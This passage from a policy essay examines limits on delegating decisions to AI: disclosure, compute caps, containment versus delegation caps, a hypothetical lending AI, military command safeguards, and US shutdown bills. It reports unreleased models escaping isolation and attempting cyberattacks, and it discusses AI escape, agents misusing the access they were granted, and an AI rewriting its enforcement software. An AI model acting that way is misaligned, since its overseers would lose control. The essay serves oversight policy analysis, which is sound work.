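Pistillo and colleagues propose separate measures for research direction. One is the automation level of each type of task, with a warning for any line of research in which AI leads every step. An average can hide such a project, because a company where AI leads 26% of the work might have a few teams in which AI leads all of it. Another measure is how much computing power agents may use on experiments without asking anyone.

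### Disclosure without a cap

None of these reports would stop a company from delegating more. If a company profits from dropping human review regardless of what its rivals do, publishing the decision won't deter it unless customers, investors or regulators punish it, and investors may prefer a company that automates faster. After Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code, the share rose above 90%. One company's figures can't show what would have happened without disclosure, but nothing in them suggests that disclosure slowed delegation.

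Disclosure could still make restraint possible. Two patient rivals may both hold back if each can see what the other is doing, and a regulator needs to be able to measure an activity to enforce a limit on it.

However, the figures would have to be trustworthy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment also left out a planned check of how much computing Anthropic uses for safety. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month safety pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

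Companies have a legitimate reason to hide their methods from competitors, but a rival deciding whether to hold back cannot rely on a report that omits the evidence. Inspectors sworn to secrecy could examine the evidence without passing it on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. As long as such access is voluntary, the company can withdraw it.

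A cap could apply to computing power, which Anthropic calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). For example, a rule might let agents use at most 1% of a company's research computing for experiments that no person has approved. Software could enforce this much as brokers' software enforces credit limits. The rule would limit how far agents could pursue their own research directions, but people could still approve everything the agents proposed, and an important experiment might fit within the 1%.

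### Slowing everyone down

Some people at these companies want a broader limit. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the open statement "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up.

Amodei was calling for AI companies to slow down while METR was in the middle of the study that found his own company, Anthropic, had roughly doubled its pace. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because he wanted the companies to slow down together, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if they do.

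Companies would need a way to measure whether they had reached a limit. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

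Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, which AI companies rarely share. He thinks loss is a useful measure but not enough on its own to set a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models in that stage. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes that AI monitoring can keep people in control. Mowshowitz notes that even this plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

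The usual objection to limiting one company is that the work will move to its rivals. Suppose five companies contribute equally to AI progress and one halves its pace. Total progress slows by only 10%, or less if the company's customers and researchers leave for the other four. The most careful company might also lose its lead to a less careful one. This is a good reason not to rely on a single company slowing its research. A national law could bind all the companies in one country, but not foreign competitors.

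The objection is much weaker when a company reserves only a few major decisions for people. If a company releases a model every eight weeks and its executives spend one of those weeks examining the evidence, the review takes an eighth of the cycle. Many companies could accept that delay even if their rivals decided in a day. But if AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same review would take half of it. The company could then cut the review to an hour and still keep its promise of human approval, unless it had also promised a minimum review time.

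## Limits on delegation compared with containment

An AI company that promises to have people approve every release has limited what it lets AI decide. But the promise does not stop an unreleased model from copying itself to a server outside the company, which is what containment is meant to prevent.

Companies contain an AI in four main ways. They isolate it, for example by running it on computers with no internet connection. They restrict its permissions, so that it can read a customer database but not change it. They monitor what it does, using people, other AI systems or both. They also keep a way to shut it down.

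Containment is meant to keep an AI within the authority it has been given, while a delegation limit restricts how much authority it is given. The two overlap wherever software enforces a limit. For example, a rule that an AI may lend at most $50 million a day is a delegation limit, and a program that blocks any loan above that total also contains the AI.

### How the two differ

| | Containment | Delegation limits |
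|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The AI does something unauthorized, or a monitor suspects that it has | A date, a sum or a type of decision, even if the AI has behaved well |
| Who bears the cost | The owner, and users whose work stops during an alarm | The owner, and customers who wait longer or pay more |
| Who wants it | Usually the owner as well as the public | Mostly outsiders, and careful firms whose rivals must follow the same rule |
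| How people notice a breach | Often through an incident, such as a login from the wrong place | Often only through an audit, since the paperwork can look normal |
| How it erodes | Exceptions accumulate, and newer models get past old defenses | Reviewers sign without reading, owners raise caps, and staff lose skills |

A delegation limit can look wasteful because it also applies to a well-behaved AI. A bank whose AI has made good loans for years still has to stop at the cap, and its managers can calculate the lost profit.

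Containment also slows AI agents down. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and its monitor wrongly stops one in 1,000. If a person needs 30 minutes to clear each false alarm and the agent waits, it loses five hours a day. A manager could recover most of that time by making the monitor less sensitive, and would be under pressure to do so if a rival already had. But a company whose AI leaks its data or breaks its systems is often one of the victims, so it has its own reasons to contain it.

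A containment failure can also change opinions quickly. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that unreleased models at leading AI companies broke out of isolated environments and attempted cyberattacks in 2026, and that lawmakers cited one breach in support of a bill on shutdown powers. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI later called for slower AI development, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. When a bank lets its AI approve more loans each year, there is no comparable event to change opinions.

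Containment can fail even if nobody relaxes it, because a stronger model may escape from an environment that held its predecessor. Delegation limits weaken mainly because people choose to loosen them. For example, a bank's board can openly raise the cap on its AI's authority and cite good results as justification. Each increase also expands the set of authorized actions, which containment does not block.

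### A lending AI that breaks no rules

Suppose a country has ten banks of equal size. One lets an AI approve business loans of up to $1 million, finds that it makes fewer bad loans than the staff did, and lays off most of its loan officers. Each year, another bank adopts the same AI. After eight years, the AI decides 80% of the country's business loans up to that limit.

Nobody chose to give one system that much influence, since each board considered only its own bank. The AI never exceeded its permissions, so the monitors found nothing wrong and nobody had a reason to shut it down.

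When many banks use the same AI, any bias in it affects the whole country. Suppose it underestimates restaurants. When only one bank used it, a restaurant owner who was refused a loan there could try another bank. If an owner applies to three of ten banks at random, the chance that all three use this AI is zero when two banks have it, about 8% when five do, and 47% when eight do. The harm might not show up in economic statistics. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that people could lose influence over an economy while it grew and they remained wealthy.

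A regulator could prevent this by barring any one AI from deciding more than 20% of the country's business loans. The third bank to apply would then have to keep its loan officers or use a different AI. The regulator would need figures from all ten banks and would have to check whether supposedly different systems shared an underlying model.

The same cap would help if the AI turned against the banks. Suppose it began approving loans to fake companies, and each bank let it lend up to $50 million a day. The most it could give away is

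number of banks × daily cap × days until someone stops it.

If each bank using the AI could lose up to $50 million a day and staff took two days to stop it, eight banks could lose up to $800 million, and two banks up to $200 million. Better monitoring reduces the number of days, while delegation limits reduce the number of banks using the AI and the amount each can lose per day. Halving any of these three numbers halves the possible loss.

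This assumes that the daily caps hold. If the AI could rewrite the software that enforces them, the formula would no longer apply.

### Which should come first

The main argument for giving containment priority is that a capable AI could ignore any limit that exists only on paper. Even an AI with little authority could break into systems that control a great deal. Such a takeover might be sudden and permanent, whereas a country that had handed over too many of its lending decisions to AI could notice and change course.

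The argument for putting delegation limits first is that an AI may never need to break out of containment. A misaligned agent can misuse the access people gave it, which is why Pistillo and colleagues regard such agents as a new kind of insider threat. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence even to AI systems that do what their operators ask.

Containment is more urgent than delegation limits for an AI that might already be able to defeat its safeguards, since a lower lending cap would hardly restrain it. But this is a poor reason to postpone the limits, because the country can change course only while it still has people who know how to judge a loan, and that time may be short. OpenAI's chief executive told the UN Security Council that AI could "move so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening", as Pistillo and colleagues report. A 20% cap is also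 much easier to introduce when one bank uses the AI than when eight do.

Caps enforced by software that the AI cannot change are a good place to start, because they work whether the AI is hostile or people are handing over too much power.

### Safeguards that commanders want

The danger can also come from an AI's owner. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) considers what happens when AI replaces the people who carry out a commander's orders. If a general orders an army to take an island, officers turn this into smaller orders, such as steering a ship to a certain point. They normally obey, but they can question an order, delay it, or refuse it if it is clearly illegal. A commander's disastrous order may therefore never reach the people with the weapons.

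AI units may obey every order. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, one crewed plane directs several drones, replacing human wingmen who could have refused an order. A lead drone could direct the others, and another AI could direct the lead drones, until a single person commanded the whole force. A hacker, a general planning a coup or a misaligned AI would then need to control only the top command position to control every drone.

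Suppose a coup needs ten officers who decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing (these figures are invented). All ten would agree in about one of every 10 million attempts. Real officers influence one another, so the true chance would be higher. A plotter with an obedient AI force, however, would not need to persuade any officers.

Torges takes three safeguards from nuclear forces, which also put enormous power in a few hands:

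- Integrity of command makes sure that units act only on genuine orders, for example by using codes to authenticate them.
- Containment, in a narrower sense than usual, limits how much of the force any one part of the command network can reach.
- Soundness of command checks the orders themselves, by requiring a second person's agreement or letting units refuse illegal ones.

Torges argues that militaries have good reasons to adopt the first two because these protect the commander's control. The third usually requires commanders' consent, and they often resist it because it constrains them.

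The distinction between restricting an AI and restricting its owner does not match the one between containment and delegation limits, because a delegation limit can also restrict the AI. One example is a cap on how many drones one AI may direct, which is similar to a rule that a lending AI may serve only two banks. A commander might welcome the drone cap as protection against a hacked or faulty system. Supporters of delegation limits may find it easier to win caps on the AI than rules that make its owner wait for someone else's approval.

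Torges's argument applies partly to companies. Managers want an AI that nobody can steal or turn against them, and have less interest in rules that slow their own decisions. But wanting a safeguard does not guarantee that it works. Knight Capital had every reason to stop its own faulty router, yet its $2 million limit could not block orders. Regulators can also impose limits that companies resist, such as Europe's two-pilot rule. Torges's argument is therefore a better guide to who will oppose a limit than to whether they will succeed.

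Governments fit the argument more closely because they write many of their own rules. The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's limits on military use is one example. Even promises to keep nuclear launch under human control fit the argument, because they leave the leader's own power intact. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

Courts and legislatures can still constrain a government. In March 2026, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. But a court usually acts only after someone sues, and few people outside a military would know if it removed a human approval step.

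### Shutdown powers in three texts

Two House bills introduced on July 23, 2026, would let the US government order a company to shut down an AI. One of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, comes from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from providing access to AI that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users or switch off the whole system.

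The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including models the company uses only internally.

Anthropic circulated a third text in Congress, a confidential draft that Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main provisions.

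| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The secretary of homeland security | The secretary of commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| What must happen first | An incident, such as an AI hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million of damage | A present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size |
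| Which dangers count | Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment, unintended harm and loss of control | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control |
| How the company can object | It can appeal, but must obey in the meantime | It can ask for a hearing and later go to court, but must normally obey in the meantime | It can argue its case before the court decides |

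The Kill Switch Act is narrower than its sponsors' description of it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the government could shut down an AI that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. Some incidents, such as concealment, could happen before anyone got hurt.

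None of these texts would likely stop the lending AI. It helped nobody build a weapon, committed no crime and did not escape. An official could argue under the Kill Switch Act that the banks never intended it to direct most of the country's credit. But each loan followed a bank's instructions, and it would be hard to prove $100 million of damage from loans that businesses never received. The FRONTIER Act also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the definition would not cover a federal government that lawfully handed too much power to AI.

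The FRONTIER Act leaves room for delegation limits. It would block new state rules for developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this provision is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53. States could still regulate how banks and other customers use AI, so a state might be able to cap an AI's share of lending.

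Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act also expire. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. An AI could return to use after 135 days because officials did nothing. Expiration protects companies from outdated orders, but it reverses the default in Utah's prescribing agreements, under which the AI loses its authority if officials don't act.

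The two House bills may also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorized the restriction and expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. If Congress passed both as written, a company could argue that some homeland security orders were unenforceable.

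Anthropic's draft bill would make a shutdown harder to obtain. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission could influence a close case, though a judge would probably consider that harm anyway.

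Anthropic has some reason to want a court involved, given its dispute with the Pentagon. Still, the draft is what we would expect from a developer if Torges is right. Hashim praises its provisions on company security and containment failures, which mostly protect a developer's control over its own models. The draft provides a weaker power to overrule the developer than the FRONTIER Act does. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

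The House bills have little time left, because any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, when its current term ends, will have to be reintroduced. In September, Semafor described a planned Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

### Switching off a system people need

A government may have the legal power to shut down an AI and still be unable to afford to use it. Let p be the probability that a suspect AI will cause a disaster, H the cost of that disaster, and D the cost of doing without the AI. Ignoring other considerations, officials should switch it off if

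p × H > D.

Suppose an AI might cause a disaster costing $200 billion. If few people depend on the AI and a shutdown would cost $1 billion, officials should shut it down once the probability of the disaster exceeds 0.5%. If most businesses depend on it and a shutdown would cost $50 billion, they should wait until the probability exceeds 25%. Officials therefore need much stronger evidence in the second case, even though the AI is equally dangerous. Anthropic's draft would require a court to consider the cost of a shutdown (D), so a company whose product had become indispensable would have a stronger defense.

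Switching off a new model is comparatively easy because customers have had little time to build their work around it. In June 2026, Anthropic blocked its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after the US government imposed export controls on them, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

A system is harder to give up when people already use or want it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that after the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, one group of officials was working to phase out the company's models over six months while another was trying to give agencies more access to them. Six months would have been far too long if the government had believed the models might cause a disaster within days.

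Shutting down the lending AI would be harder still. Suppose businesses submit 20,000 loan applications a day and a loan officer can decide ten. The AI handles 16,000 at eight banks, and 400 officers handle the other 4,000 at the remaining two. If the government shuts down the AI and the officers manage to decide 25% more applications, they can take on 1,000 of the AI's 16,000. The backlog then grows by 15,000 a day and reaches 300,000 after 20 working days.

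If the 20% cap had kept the AI to two banks and the other eight still used loan officers, their 1,600 officers could take over the AI's 4,000 daily applications by working 25% harder. The cap would make the shutdown switch usable, but it would help less if the eight banks had bought other AI systems that the government might also need to switch off.

The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this problem. When officials write the detailed rules, they must consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. An earlier version would be quick to install but might have the same flaw. *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, similarly proposes that the government keep the power to stop a military AI system, return to a previous version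 and continue essential operations if its relationship with the supplier failed.

Human backup for AI may disappear earlier than expected. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people and companies have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. For example, students might stop training as loan officers while most banks still employ loan officers, leaving too few people to take over from AI ten years later.

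The duties in the Kill Switch Act also fall on the companies that provide the AI, but the backup for the AI has to exist at the banks, hospitals and power companies that use it. A provider can keep an old model ready to run, but only a bank can keep its own loan officers employed. A banking regulator could require each bank to show that it can handle urgent applications without the AI, and lower the AI's lending cap at any bank that fails.
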